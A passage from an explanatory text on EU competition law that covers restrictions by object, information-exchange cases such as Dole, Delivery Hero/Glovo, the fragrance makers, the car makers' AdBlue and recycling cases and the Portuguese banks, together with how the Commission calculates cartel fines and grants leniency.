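In 2014, the Court tightened the test in *Groupement des cartes bancaires v Commission* (C-67/13 P) (*Cartes Bancaires*). A group of French banks ran a joint payment card system and had adopted new fees for members that issued many cards but signed up few shops to accept them. The group said it wanted to stop these banks from benefiting from a network others had built. The Commission thought the fees were meant to keep newer banks from issuing cheaper cards, and the General Court agreed that they restricted competition by object.

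The Court of Justice set that judgment aside. It held that the by-object category must be interpreted strictly and that the essential criterion is whether the coordination reveals "a sufficient degree of harm to competition". The General Court had explained why the fees were capable of restricting competition, but not why they were harmful enough for the Commission to skip the analysis of their effects. The fees could fall within the scope of Article 101 because they were capable of restricting competition, but that alone did not make them a restriction by object.

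The Court gave price-fixing cartels as its example of conduct that meets the standard, because experience shows that they reduce output and raise prices. It sent the French banks' case back to the General Court, which in 2016 still upheld the finding of an infringement, on the basis of the fees' effects.

In *Budapest Bank* (C-228/18), decided in 2020, the Court of Justice gave experience a larger role. Hungarian banks had agreed on a uniform interchange fee, the amount a shop's bank pays the customer's bank for each card payment. The agreement might have kept fees down, even though it looks like price fixing. Visa and Mastercard competed for banks to issue their cards, and a higher fee made a card more attractive to the issuing bank, so competition might have pushed fees up without the agreement.

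The Court held that an authority needs "sufficiently reliable and robust experience" to classify an agreement as a restriction by object without examining its effects. On the information before it, the Court saw no such experience with agreements of this kind, but it left the final assessment to the Hungarian court. Advocate General Michal Bobek had compared this classification to recognising a fish. If something looks and smells like a fish, an authority may treat it as one, unless something odd about it calls for a closer look.

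The Dutch tribunal's position in *T-Mobile* now seems less mistaken than it did in 2009. The tribunal was right that experience should help decide which practices an authority can condemn without studying their effects. Its mistake was to require that a practice almost always cause harm regardless of the market, a condition the Court has never adopted.

### What remains of *T-Mobile*

The two card cases did not affect the presumption of causal connection or the rule that a single meeting can suffice, because that presumption and that rule concern what counts as a concerted practice, not how harmful it must be. An authority relying on a by-object restriction still does not have to prove actual harm or a direct link to consumer prices.

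The test in paragraph 31 is no longer enough by itself. An authority has to show that the exchange was sufficiently harmful by its nature, in its context, not just that harm was conceivable. The narrower formula in paragraph 41 fits this stricter test well, because a company that learns the timing, extent and details of a competitor's next move has much less reason to fear that move. The Court still used this reasoning in its 2024 judgment on the Portuguese banks.

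The Dutch meeting would probably still count as a restriction by object today. The five companies that controlled every network discussed an imminent cut in something close to a price, and authorities have long experience of how competitors use such discussions. The stricter test makes more difference when the information is vague or concerns something other than price, or when the exchange has a plausible benefit for competition. In such cases an authority can no longer rely on the exchange being merely capable of restricting competition, and has to explain why this information, in this market, would make the companies compete less.

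## Bananas and food delivery: fines for sharing future intentions

The Dutch mobile operators had discussed a particular cut in a particular month, but managers of competing companies often say only that the market seems strong or that prices ought to rise next week. The European Court of Justice considered such talk in *Dole v Commission* (C-286/13 P) in 2015, the year after it tightened the by-object test in *Cartes Bancaires*. It upheld a €45.6 million fine on the fruit company Dole, even though the prices Dole had discussed with its competitors were not the prices customers paid.

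### The Wednesday calls

Between 2000 and 2002, green bananas reached the ports of northern Europe every week after a two-week voyage from Latin America. Importers sold them to retail chains and to companies that ripened them. Every Thursday morning Chiquita, Dole and Weichert, a German importer that sold Del Monte bananas, each set a quotation price for its own brand and announced it to customers. Some customers then negotiated the price they actually paid, usually from Thursday afternoon. Others had supply contracts with a fixed price or a pricing formula.

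Dole spoke to Chiquita and Weichert separately by telephone, usually on Wednesdays, before any of the three had set its quotation price for the coming week. Nobody kept notes, so the account in the European Commission's *Case COMP/39188* (2008) relies on phone records, internal emails and what the companies told investigators.

Much of the talk was about supply, such as the weather, how much green fruit was in port, how much yellow fruit the ripeners still had, or a ship that had broken down. But the managers also told one another whether quotation prices were likely to rise, fall or stay the same, and sometimes by how much, for example "one EUR up". Dole estimated that it discussed price trends in about half of its Wednesday calls with Chiquita. Chiquita described a second call early on Thursday, often just before its own internal pricing call. Later that morning the companies exchanged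 the prices they had set, so each could check whether the others had done what they had indicated.

Chiquita's emails show that it had come to expect these calls. On a Thursday in August 2002, Dole surprised Chiquita's managers by announcing its price without speaking to Chiquita first. Dole then rang a more senior manager to explain the move and said that the price paid by Aldi, the supermarket chain, would "certainly" move by €2 as well. Dole later argued that the episode proved it set its prices independently. The Commission replied that a company which sometimes cheats on its competitors is still responsible for coordinating with them.

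In January 2003, just after the period for which the Commission could prove an infringement, Chiquita raised a price it had already announced to customers. Its managing director said he did not want to let Dole and Del Monte down.

### Why quotation prices were enough

Dole argued before the Court that quotation prices were far removed from actual prices, and that every market participant in the investigation had said so. On this argument, a competitor who knew on Wednesday that Dole's quotation price was going up still did not know what price Dole would accept on Thursday afternoon.

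In *Dole Food and Dole Fresh Fruit Europe v Commission* (2015), the European Court of Justice relied on the lower court's finding that traders read quotation prices as signals of where banana prices were heading, and that some contracts tied the actual price directly to a quotation price. The Court also repeated its ruling in *T-Mobile* that a by-object restriction needs no direct link to consumer prices.

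A starting price can matter even if nobody pays it. Suppose an importer quotes €14 a box and its customers usually bargain it down by €2. It would like to quote €14.50 next week, but if its main competitor doesn't raise its own quote, customers will use that quote to argue for a bigger discount. If the competitor says on Wednesday that it is going up too, the importer can raise its quote with much less risk. Customers may still get €2 off, but they would then pay €12.50 instead of €12.

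Dole also argued that the employees who made the calls had no authority to set prices. The Court answered that they took part in Dole's internal pricing meetings. The Chiquita employee did not make the final pricing decision either, but he joined his company's Thursday pricing call and recommended a price based partly on what he had learned from Dole. He did not tell his colleagues where the information came from.

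Dole pointed out that anyone could look up the weather. The Commission answered that a competitor's opinion of public facts is not itself public. Other importers could read about a storm in Central America without knowing whether Dole thought it justified a higher price.

Chilling Competition (2015), a blog on EU competition law, described the calls as "in a sense pure gossip". That is a fair description of some of them, but information from the calls was used in a competitor's pricing recommendation. A stronger criticism is that the Court did not say where gossip ends and unlawful exchange begins. It quoted the narrow formula from *T-Mobile* about the timing, extent and details of a company's next move, but approved the Commission's decision on the broader ground that the calls reduced uncertainty about competitors' foreseeable conduct. It also held that the Commission did not have to list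 every subject that competitors may not discuss. A manager therefore cannot tell from the judgment whether it is safe to talk to a competitor only about port stocks.

The Commission originally also objected to the companies' exchanges of volume data, but did not find them to be an infringement. It treated the Thursday exchange of prices already set as a way of monitoring the Wednesday calls, not as a separate infringement. It also dropped its case against two other suppliers, Fyffes and Leon Van Parys.

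The companies it did hold liable had about 40 to 45 per cent of the market, far less than the tractor makers or the Dutch operators. According to Lexgo's *The General Court upholds infringement by object through information exchange*, the General Court rejected the argument in the earlier Dole judgment that an information exchange must be part of a wider cartel to restrict competition by object. The same question arose again in the Portuguese banks case.

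### How the Commission calculates a fine

The Commission worked out the banana fines under its 2006 Fining Guidelines, which it still uses. The calculation runs in this order:

1. It takes the company's annual sales of the product in the area concerned, normally for the last full business year of the infringement. These are the relevant sales. They include sales to customers who paid no more than they would have done anyway.
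2. It multiplies them by a gravity percentage of up to 30 per cent, which depends on the nature of the infringement, the companies' combined market share, the area covered and whether they put the arrangement into practice. For cartels the percentage starts at 15.
3. It multiplies the result by the length of the infringement in years. Under the 2006 text, anything shorter than six months counts as half a year. The European Commission now counts the days on which the company took part.
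4. It adds a one-off sum of 15 to 25 per cent of annual sales, known as the entry fee, however short the infringement was.
5. It raises the total for a repeat offender or a ringleader, for example, and lowers it for a company that played a limited part. It can also add something for a very large company, which might hardly notice an ordinary fine.
6. It cuts the fine to 10 per cent of the group's worldwide turnover in the previous business year if the total is higher than that.
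7. It takes off any reduction for leniency, which rewards companies that report a cartel or supply evidence of it, and 10 per cent if the company settles.

In exceptional cases the Commission can also lower a fine that would destroy a company, but making a loss is not enough.

In the banana case, the gravity percentage was 15 per cent, the duration was three years and the entry fee was 15 per cent. The basic amount was therefore 60 per cent of one year's sales, which the Commission rounded down.

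| | Chiquita | Dole | Weichert and Del Monte |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant sales** | €347.6 million | €190.6 million | €82.6 million |
| **Basic amount** | €208 million | €114 million | €49 million |
| **Reduction for circumstances** | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| **Amount before leniency** | €83.2 million | €45.6 million | €14.7 million |
| **Reduction for leniency** | 100% | None | None |
| **Fine in 2008** | €0 | €45.6 million | €14.7 million |

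The Commission gave all the companies the 60 per cent reduction because the EU regulated banana imports heavily at the time and because the companies had coordinated quotation prices. Dole's argument about quotation prices did not save it from liability, but helped to reduce its fine by €68.4 million.

The Commission reduced Weichert's fine by a further 10 per cent because there was too little evidence that Weichert knew, or could have foreseen, that Dole was also talking to Chiquita. It held Del Monte jointly liable for the fine because it concluded that Del Monte, which held about 80 per cent of Weichert's capital through a subsidiary, had decisive influence over Weichert. Del Monte contested this in its own appeal, *Fresh Del Monte Produce v Commission*.

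### The price of a short conversation

Suppose that Norda, the invented ferry company, sells €200 million of freight transport on its route each year, and the Commission finds that its call to Velin about a 6 per cent increase led to an infringement lasting half a year. With a gravity percentage of 15 and an entry fee of 15 per cent, the basic amount is:

- €200 million × 15% × 0.5 = €15 million for gravity and duration
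- €200 million × 15% = €30 million for the entry fee
- €45 million in total

Two thirds of the fine is the entry fee, which doesn't depend on how long the infringement lasted. For a one-day infringement, the part based on duration would shrink to about €82,000, but Norda would still face a fine of slightly more than €30 million. For a three-year infringement, the fine would be €120 million, and the entry fee would be only a quarter of it. The European Commission's *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021) confirms that the fee is intended to deter companies from even trying out a cartel.

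To deter companies from coordinating in secret, a fine has to be larger than the gain, because they do not expect the authorities to catch them every time. A 6 per cent increase on half a year's sales would bring Norda about €6 million if it kept all its customers, and some of that might have come without the call. A €45 million fine would outweigh that gain only if Norda thought it had more than about a 13 per cent chance of having to pay. If the fine were €15 million, the chance would have to be more than 40 per cent.

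Under the Guidelines, the Commission "will" add the entry fee for price-fixing, market-sharing and output limitation between competitors, and may add it for other particularly harmful infringements. The banana companies had never agreed on a price, but the Commission classified their calls as price fixing and charged the fee. It would probably treat Norda's call about a 6 per cent increase the same way. The fee is less certain when competitors exchange information on something other than price, as the car makers did when they discussed emissions technology. If Norda had done the same, the Commission could leave out the fee, which would reduce Norda's fine to €15 million, and might also choose a gravity percentage below 15.

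The turnover cap helps mainly small companies that sell little besides the product concerned. If Norda's worldwide turnover were €300 million, its fine could not exceed €30 million. If it belonged to a shipping group with a turnover of €5 billion, the cap would be €500 million and would not reduce its fine. Dole's cap was also about €500 million, more than ten times its fine.

### Why Chiquita paid nothing

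Chiquita had the largest sales of the three and would have been fined €83.2 million without immunity. It applied for immunity on 8 April 2005, and the Commission granted it conditionally on 3 May. Until then, the Commission lacked the evidence it needed to inspect anyone. On 2 June, its officials made unannounced inspections at the offices of Dole, Weichert and others.

Only the first company to come forward with sufficient evidence can escape the whole fine. It must also stop taking part in the infringement, cooperate fully until the end of the procedure and not have forced anyone else to join. Later applicants can have their fines reduced by up to 50 per cent, depending on how early they apply and how much their evidence adds.

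Dole and Weichert asked for lower fines because they had cooperated too. The Commission refused, since answering its questions on time is a legal duty, and the companies' voluntary submissions had mostly served their own defence. Dole also got no credit for stopping promptly once the Commission intervened, because under the Guidelines that does not reduce the fine for a secret cartel.

Leniency is a particular danger to people who rely on leaving no written record. The banana managers kept no notes of their calls, but the other person on each call was a witness, whose employer could save tens of millions of euros by reporting it. That incentive has since weakened. According to Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Fines Delivery Hero and Glovo EUR 329 Million*, leniency applications have declined in recent years, partly because immunity from a fine does not protect a company from customers'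 damages claims.

### Delivery Hero and Glovo

On 17 July 2018 Delivery Hero, a food delivery company based in Berlin, bought a minority stake in Glovo, a competitor based in Barcelona. The stake was 16 per cent, according to Taylor Wessing's *Two firsts for the EU Commission* (2025), and gave Delivery Hero the right to appoint a member of Glovo's board. Delivery Hero invested more over the next three years but did not control Glovo until July 2022.

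From September 2018 the companies exchanged far more information than the banana importers had shared in their calls. The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 2 June 2025* (2025) lists current prices, future pricing intentions, present and future capacity, commercial strategy, forecasts of demand and sales, and costs. The exchanges became much rarer in December 2018, mainly because the companies disagreed about where each should expand, and stayed rare for about a year. The Commission classified the exchange as a restriction by object.

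The shareholding made this easy, because an investor normally wants to know how its investment is doing and a board member normally sees budgets and expansion plans. When the investor is also a competitor, those papers show it a competitor's intentions. MLex's *Delivery Hero and Glovo fined €329 million by EU* (2025) reports that the stake gave Delivery Hero access to sensitive documents and influence over Glovo's decisions. The Commission stressed that owning part of a competitor is not illegal in itself. But a minority stake without control leaves the two companies separate undertakings, so Article 101 still applies to the information they exchange. The infringement ended in July 2022, when Delivery Hero took control and the two became a single undertaking.

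The Commission also classified two other practices as restrictions by object. The companies agreed not to recruit each other's staff, at first only managers and other key employees, and from October 2018 everyone except the delivery riders. This was the first time the Commission had fined companies for a no-poach agreement, according to Agence Europe's *Fines totalling €329 million imposed on Delivery Hero and Glovo*. From January 2020 the companies also divided up the market. Each stayed out of countries where the other was present, they coordinated which of them would enter new ones, and they used acquisitions to remove the remaining overlaps.

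The fines were €223.285 million for Delivery Hero and €105.732 million for Glovo, according to Nairametrics' *EU Commission fines Hero and Glovo €329 million* (2025). They were for a single infringement made up of all three kinds of conduct, and the Commission's summary does not divide the fines among them, so it is wrong to cite the €329 million as a fine for exchanging information alone. Market sharing alone would have justified a heavy fine, and it lasted for two and a half of the infringement's four years.

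The Commission based its calculation on average sales for 2019 to 2021 instead of the usual last full year, which it may do if sales changed a great deal during an infringement. It also departed from its usual method by counting only a percentage of sales for the periods when the infringement was more limited, including most of the time before January 2020. Claims Journal's *Delivery Hero Hit by $376 Million Fine for Glovo Cartel* (2025) reports Delivery Hero as saying that the settlement was nearly 20 per cent lower than anticipated, partly for this reason.

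Glovo's basic amount exceeded the cap of 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, so the Commission reduced it to the cap and then took off 10 per cent for settling. The final fine implies a cap of about €117.5 million and a turnover of about €1.17 billion.

### The fragrance makers

On 25 November 2026 the Commission fined three companies that make scents for perfumes, shampoos and detergents a total of €471.9 million. Givaudan must pay €252.4 million, Firmenich €137.7 million and International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF) €81.9 million. According to Market Business News' *EU fines fragrance suppliers €471.9 million over exchanges of pricing information*, the companies told one another between March 2019 and March 2023 how they were dealing with Unilever, the consumer goods company. They shared possible price increases, negotiation tactics and plans for an energy surcharge.

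The banana importers announced their quotation prices to all their customers within a day of the calls, whereas the fragrance makers were negotiating privately with one very large buyer. The buyer's main advantage was that it could play them off against each other, but even a powerful customer can do this only if its suppliers are uncertain about one another's demands. Such a buyer may tell one supplier that another wants an increase of only 3 per cent. The supplier cannot be sure whether this is true, and may lower its own demand to be safe. If the other supplier has already disclosed that it is asking for 8 per cent, the bluff fails.

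Here too, the fines covered conduct other than the information exchange. The three companies discussed how to respond when Unilever asked about ingredients and costs, and agreed not to actively recruit each other's staff on the Unilever account. Givaudan and IFF also exchanged information about other customers. All three companies settled, and PYMNTS's *EU Fines Fragrance Giants $516.5 Million Over Unilever Cartel* (2026) reports further reductions of 20 to 50 per cent for cooperating with investigators. Libnanews' *Fragrance agreement* reports that the Commission took account of Firmenich's more limited role in some of the exchanges.

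The Commission published no estimate of how much more shoppers had paid. An authority that has to show effects has a much harder case to prove. Spain's National Court annulled large fines on tobacco companies for exchanging information. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cartel Intel* (2026), the ruling confirms that the Spanish authority must meet a strict standard when proving anti-competitive effects in such cases.

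## Car emissions: rivals who discussed technical development

In July 2021 the Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group (which includes Audi and Porsche) for coordinating with Daimler on how their diesel cars would clean exhaust gases. At technical meetings, the car makers had discussed matters such as the size of a tank used in this cleaning. The Commission classified the coordination as a restriction by object, although it did not concern prices, as the exchanges between the banana importers, Delivery Hero and the fragrance makers had, or costs or sales volumes. The Commission relied on the words "technical development" in the treaty's list of examples, and had never before found a cartel on that ground alone.

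### Why the size of a tank matters

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) systems inject AdBlue, a solution of urea in water, into the exhaust, and a reaction in the catalytic converter then turns the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The car carries its AdBlue in a separate tank, which needs refilling from time to time.

A car that injects more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better in some driving conditions, but it empties its AdBlue tank sooner. Suppose a car uses 1 litre per 1,000 km and has a 10-litre tank, which lasts 10,000 km. If the engineers double the dose, they need a 20-litre tank to keep the same range. A bigger tank makes the car heavier, which raises fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions, and it takes up room that the designers want for other things.

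A manufacturer could therefore have good reasons to fit a small tank. In 2007, EU law had introduced minimum standards for nitrogen oxide emissions, to take effect in stages, and each manufacturer had to decide whether to do more than they required. Article 101 allowed a manufacturer to do only the minimum, as long as it made that decision independently of its competitors.

### The agreement and the exchange

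The engineers met regularly in groups known as "circles of five", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. According to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish version of the decision's official summary, the three groups agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small AdBlue tanks in Europe, with a range of 10,000 km. They assumed a car would use 0.8 to 1 litre per 1,000 km, so they thought this meant tanks of 8 to 10 litres for most manufacturers. In 2011 they confirmed smaller tanks as a medium-term goal. The infringement ended on 1 October 2014, when they acknowledged at a meeting that they would not be able to agree on a uniform size.

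The carmakers also signalled to one another that they would not try to do better than the emissions rules required, even though they knew their cars could clean exhaust more effectively in some real driving conditions by using more AdBlue.

They also exchanged information on the tank size, range and assumed average AdBlue consumption of their models. Skrine's *Collusion to limit or control technological development may be anti-competitive* reports that some of this information concerned future models. If a competitor plans a 16-litre tank with a range of 16,000 km, its cars will use about 1 litre of AdBlue per 1,000 km on average. From that figure, an engineer can roughly estimate how much exhaust cleaning the competitor plans, although a car with a different exhaust system may need less AdBlue for the same result.

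The Commission treated the coordination on tank sizes, the signals about the legal minimum and the exchange of figures as one continuous infringement made up of "agreements or concerted practices". It found that the exchange had increased the existing transparency between the three groups. It did not decide whether the exchange would have been unlawful without the agreement. The decision therefore shows that the Commission will treat coordination on product quality as a restriction by object, but it is weak authority for treating an exchange of technical data alone as one.

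The signals are closer to a pure disclosure of intentions. A manufacturer may have to decide whether to give up luggage space for a 20-litre tank that would make its car cleaner. If a competitor might bring out a cleaner model, keeping a smaller tank risks losing buyers who care about emissions, so the larger tank may be worth the space. That risk is much smaller once the manufacturer's main competitors have indicated that they will stop at the legal minimum. It can then keep the small tank without having promised anything.

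The Commission found that the conduct restricted competition on cleaning beyond the legal requirements and on the convenience of refilling less often, both of which buyers might care about.

These findings were much narrower than the original charges. Auto Express' *EU accuses BMW, Daimler and VW of emissions collusion* reported that in April 2019 the Commission alleged coordination on AdBlue dosing strategies between 2006 and 2014, and on delaying particle filters for petrol cars. The Commission dropped the filter allegation for lack of evidence. On dosing, the final decision covers the assumed average consumption but not the software that controls the injection. The decision also does not cover the illegal devices that some diesel cars used to cheat in emissions tests, and the Commission said it had no indication that the three groups had colluded on those.

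### What the engineers were allowed to do together

On the day of the decision, Olivier Guersent, head of the Commission's competition department, wrote to the companies about the rest of their work on SCR systems. The letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), lists eight kinds of cooperation that the department saw no reason to investigate further. MLex reported that Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, said the letter would also serve as guidance for companies outside the cartel.

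| What the manufacturers did together | Why the department did not pursue it |
|---|---|
| **Developed a software platform for AdBlue dosing** | Each manufacturer set it up separately for its own models, and the platform did not appear to make the systems less effective |
| **Focused joint development on liquid SCR systems** | Each could still develop and sell other systems |
| **Standardised the filler neck** | Drivers can use any bottle or pump, which saves money, and the neck did not appear to affect cleaning |
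| **Wrote common specifications for certain parts** | These were minimum requirements, and each manufacturer could ask for more |
| **Discussed quality standards for AdBlue** | Producers can make one product that suits all the cars |
| **Discussed how to warn drivers to refill** | Buyers did not appear to choose a car for its warning system, and a standard one can help them when they change cars |
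| **Discussed a supply network for AdBlue** | They could not sell the cars without one, and data on expected demand had to be anonymous and aggregated |
| **Prepared a common position on future emissions laws** | They were trying only to influence legislation, and were not to use the discussions to coordinate on the market |

The AdBlue filler neck and tank affect competition differently. A standard neck lets drivers refill any car at any pump without limiting how clean a manufacturer can make the car. Tank size does limit this, because cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, and drivers dislike refilling often.

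The common specifications for parts are even closer to the unlawful conduct, since both involved a minimum standard. The specifications set the minimum performance for a part, and BMW could still order a better one. Emissions law also set a minimum that BMW was free to exceed, but the manufacturers turned it into something like a maximum by indicating to one another that none of them would aim higher.

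The condition on the supply network resembles the one in the tractor case, where the Commission let manufacturers exchange industry totals but not recent figures for each manufacturer. A fuel company deciding how many AdBlue pumps to build needs to know how much AdBlue all diesel cars will use. Neither the fuel company nor Daimler needs to know BMW's share of that total.

Norda and Velin, the two invented ferry companies, could agree in the same way on a standard plug for electricity from the quay, so that either company's ships could switch off their engines in both ports. They could also agree on a minimum standard for the cables. But if Norda's chief engineer tells Velin's that Norda will not cut its ships' emissions below the legal limit before 2030, Velin can cancel its order for cleaner engines without worrying about losing environmentally conscious customers to Norda. The companies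 need to share technical information to make the plug fit, but they don't need to share their plans for emissions.

Lawyers disagreed about how clear the boundary is. Wolters Kluwer called it clear, saying that companies may cooperate but may not limit the full potential of a technology. That rule is too simple, because the department accepted the manufacturers' joint focus on liquid systems even though it may well have left other technologies less developed than they could have been. It did so because each company remained free to pursue those technologies. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Law Newsletter* (2021) found it "not straightforward" to separate restrictive cooperation from the kind that encourages innovation, especially as the cooperation had helped to develop SCR systems.

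The letter is also not a guarantee, because it gives the department's view rather than a Commission decision, and several of its reasons depend on the facts. For example, if buyers began to choose cars for their warning systems, the reason for letting competitors discuss those systems would largely disappear.

### The fines and Daimler's immunity

The Commission calculated the fines using its normal method for cartels, applying a gravity percentage of 16 per cent and an entry fee of 16 per cent to each group's 2013 sales of new diesel cars with SCR systems. Because the infringement had lasted 1,925 days, each group's fine before reductions was about equal to one year of those sales. The Commission chose to charge the entry fee, which was not mandatory in a case about technical development.

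All the companies then received a 20 per cent reduction because the Commission had never penalised a cartel solely for limiting technical development, and another 10 per cent for settling. BMW paid €372.8 million. Without the 20 per cent reduction, it would have paid about €466 million. The Volkswagen group paid €502.4 million after a further 45 per cent reduction for cooperating. The fines totalled €875.2 million.

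Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it was the first to report the contacts, in December 2015. Volkswagen applied for leniency in July 2016, so two of the three groups had come forward before the Commission inspected the companies in October 2017. Customers who claimed damages from Daimler could still rely on the Commission's decision as proof of the infringement.

BMW never applied for leniency because it considered the allegations exaggerated. It had set aside about €1.4 billion in 2019 to cover a possible fine, so it could release around €1 billion when the Commission dropped most of the charges.

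### BMW's objections

BMW settled but continued to criticise the case. Its press officer Rebstock, in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, described it as "uncharted territory" for competition law. BMW was right that there was no earlier fine of this kind. In 2014 the Commission accused Honeywell and DuPont of limiting the development of a new refrigerant for car air conditioning, but it closed that investigation in 2017 after the complainants withdrew. Even so, the illegality was clear from the letter of the law, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission breaks new ground by fining German carmakers* put it, because the treaty expressly mentions technical development. The Commission accepted novelty as a reason for a lower fine but not as a defence.

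BMW also pointed out that the manufacturers had not fixed prices or divided up territories. This was a weak objection after *T-Mobile*. Companies compete on quality as well as price. If competitors agree to make a product worse than they could make it, customers get less for their money even if the price stays the same.

A more serious objection is that the talks changed nothing. The Commission itself found that the manufacturers never introduced uniform tanks and that they fitted much larger tanks than they had discussed. Rebstock explained that BMW had put two tanks in most of its diesel cars. But companies can infringe Article 101 by making an agreement with an anti-competitive object even if they never carry it out. If the talks were instead treated as a concerted practice, BMW could have tried to rebut the presumption of a causal connection between the talks and its market conduct, as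 the travel agencies could in *Eturas*.

The two tanks might not have been enough for that. BMW said it fitted them because too few filling stations would sell AdBlue. That explains why it wanted a long range, but does not show that it had decided independently how thoroughly to clean the exhaust. BMW's better evidence was that it had taken a different technical approach from the start, adding a second device that stored nitrogen oxides, and that its cars performed very well in real driving.

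BMW added that the talks were not secret, since the manufacturers had told the oil industry and two trade associations what they were trying to achieve. Secrecy can help prove that managers knew they were doing wrong, but Article 101 also applies to open coordination. BMW accepted in the settlement that there had been "excessive transparency" about tank sizes, ranges and average consumption.

No court reviewed the Commission's findings. The companies could still appeal after settling, but each had acknowledged its part in the cartel and its liability. Daily Sabah reported that the Commission had also narrowed its investigation to make sure it could prove the charges.

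A court might have questioned the by-object classification more closely. Guersent's letter described the conduct as "by its very nature capable of restricting competition", which is close to the wording of *T-Mobile*. That has not been enough by itself since *Cartes Bancaires*, and no earlier cartel decision of this kind supplied the experience that the Court looked for in *Budapest Bank*. The Commission would have had to argue that an understanding not to exceed a quality standard is similar enough to a limit on output for the same experience to apply, or show the harm by analysing this market closely. That argument would probably have succeeded for the signals about the legal minimum, but it would have been harder to make for the exchange of figures alone, particularly for models that buyers could already inspect.

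### Silence about recycling

In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 car manufacturers and their European trade association, ACEA, about €458 million over the recycling of old cars. Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million* reproduces the Commission's announcement. The manufacturers had agreed not to advertise how much of an old car could be recycled, recovered and reused, or how much recycled material their new cars contained. They set this out in the ELV (end-of-life vehicle) Charta, which was meant to "avoid a competitive race", according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*.

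The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that car manufacturers had agreed not to advertise recyclability above the legal minimum of 85 per cent, even when the true figure was higher (*Car industry settles competition law case*). The emissions case concerned the quality of the product itself, whereas here a manufacturer could still build a more recyclable car but had agreed not to advertise it as such. In practice the difference is small, because a manufacturer that can't tell customers its cars are 95 per cent recyclable gains few customers by reaching that figure, and so has less reason to spend money on it.

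The Commission reduced Renault's fine because the company had expressly asked for an exemption from the ban on advertising recycled material. Mercedes-Benz, as Daimler is now called, had again reported the cartel and paid no fine.

The €458 million in fines covered the manufacturers' silence about recycling, their agreement not to pay the companies that dismantle old cars, and their exchange of sensitive information about their individual contracts with those companies. The last two concerned the price of a service, and the Commission has much more experience of condemning conduct of that kind. All the companies settled this case too.

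## The Portuguese banks: information exchange with no cartel attached

In September 2019 the Portuguese competition authority fined 14 banks a total of €225 million for exchanging information about their lending terms. The authority accused the banks of nothing beyond the exchange itself, whereas the car makers had also agreed on tank sizes and the Commission had classified the banana importers' calls as price fixing. The banks argued that an exchange of information alone could not be harmful enough to count as a restriction by object. The European Court of Justice rejected that argument on 29 July 2024 in *Banco BPN/BIC Português* (C-298/22). A later ruling in Lisbon found that the time limit for punishing the banks had already expired by the date of that judgment.

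### What the banks told one another

The 14 banks included the six largest in Portugal, which managed 83 per cent of the country's banking assets in 2013, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024). The exchange lasted from May 2002 to March 2013 and concerned home loans, consumer credit and loans to companies. It covered three kinds of information:

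- **Credit spreads.** A spread is the difference between the interest rate a bank charges a borrower and the rate at which the bank itself normally borrows. The banks shared both current and future spreads.
- **Risk variables.** Banks used these to set a spread for each level of customer risk, depending on factors such as the customer's income and the cost of the property.
- **Production volumes.** These figures showed how much each bank had lent in the previous month, broken down into detailed subcategories that no other source provided.

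A competitor that knows a bank's spread can work out its interest rate, because the rest of the rate is generally known. Suppose Euribor, an index of the rates at which euro-area banks lend to one another, is 2 per cent. A bank tells a competitor that its spread on low-risk home loans will rise from 1 to 1.3 percentage points on Monday. The competitor then knows that the bank will offer low-risk borrowers 3.3 per cent. On a loan of €150,000, the increase costs the borrower about €450 in the first year.

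Bank employees passed on the information by telephone and email, with the full knowledge of senior managers. Público's *Bancos agiam em circuito fechado* (2024) describes how an employee of the bank BCP asked a counterpart at Montepio, a mutual savings bank, about Montepio's fees. The Montepio employee set out his bank's plans two days later. The next day she told him BCP's position, asked about Montepio's spreads and suggested that they continue by telephone.

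From the middle of 2008 Euribor fell sharply, but Portuguese banks raised their spreads on new home loans, so borrowers benefited less from the fall. Weaker competition between the banks could explain the higher spreads, but so could the greater risk of lending in a financial crisis. The authority did not have to decide between these explanations, because it treated the exchange as a restriction by object.

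### Why the missing cartel mattered

Companies that have fixed a price have an obvious reason to exchange information, since each wants to check that the others are keeping to the agreement. An authority that finds no such agreement has to explain why the exchange was harmful enough by itself that its effects don't need to be examined.

Most of the banks challenged the fines in the Portuguese Competition Court. In April 2022 that court ruled on which facts the authority had proved. It thought the exchange could lead to informal coordination but knew of no precedent for an informal exchange without a cartel, so it asked the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling.

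Guyon and Klein (2024), in *The ECJ is Not Banking on Credit Institutions (Banco BPN Case)*, describe the result as the first ruling by the Court of Justice that a standalone information exchange may restrict competition by object. The ruling was less surprising than this suggests, because the General Court had already rejected the argument that there must be a wider cartel in *Dole*. The lack of an exact precedent did not help the banks, because an earlier case about a similar exchange in the same sector makes an authority's task easier but is not required (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Sentencia del Tribunal de Justicia (Sala Quinta)*, 2024, Spanish text).

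The banks could not rely on *Asnef-Equifax* either. In that case, lenders used a Spanish credit register to share information about particular borrowers, which helped each lender judge who would repay. The Portuguese court found that the 14 banks' data could not serve this purpose because it showed nothing about individual customers.

### Confidential and strategic information

The Court applied the usual test for restrictions by object, which is based on the content of an exchange, its economic and legal context, and its objectives.

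On the content of the information exchanged, the Court accepted that markets need some transparency, but repeated from *T-Mobile* that each company must remain uncertain at least about the "timing, extent and details" of its competitors' future changes.

An authority examines the context to make sure that nothing about the particular market undermines the assumption that exchanges of this kind are harmful.

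The objectives are the immediate aims of the exchange, which a court infers from its form and context. If the exchange makes sense only as a way of avoiding competition, it is a restriction by object even if the companies presented it as something else.

An authority can prove that the content is harmful enough by showing that the information could only lead sensible, profit-seeking companies to tacitly follow the same course. Whether it can show this depends heavily on the market. A bank that learns of a competitor's higher spread will raise its own only if it does not expect to lose customers to other lenders, so the argument is strongest when the main companies in a concentrated market exchange information and newcomers find it hard to enter.

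But the Court held at paragraphs 60 to 62 that an authority does not always have to go that far. It is enough that the exchange removes uncertainty about what competitors will do, which requires the information to be both confidential and strategic.

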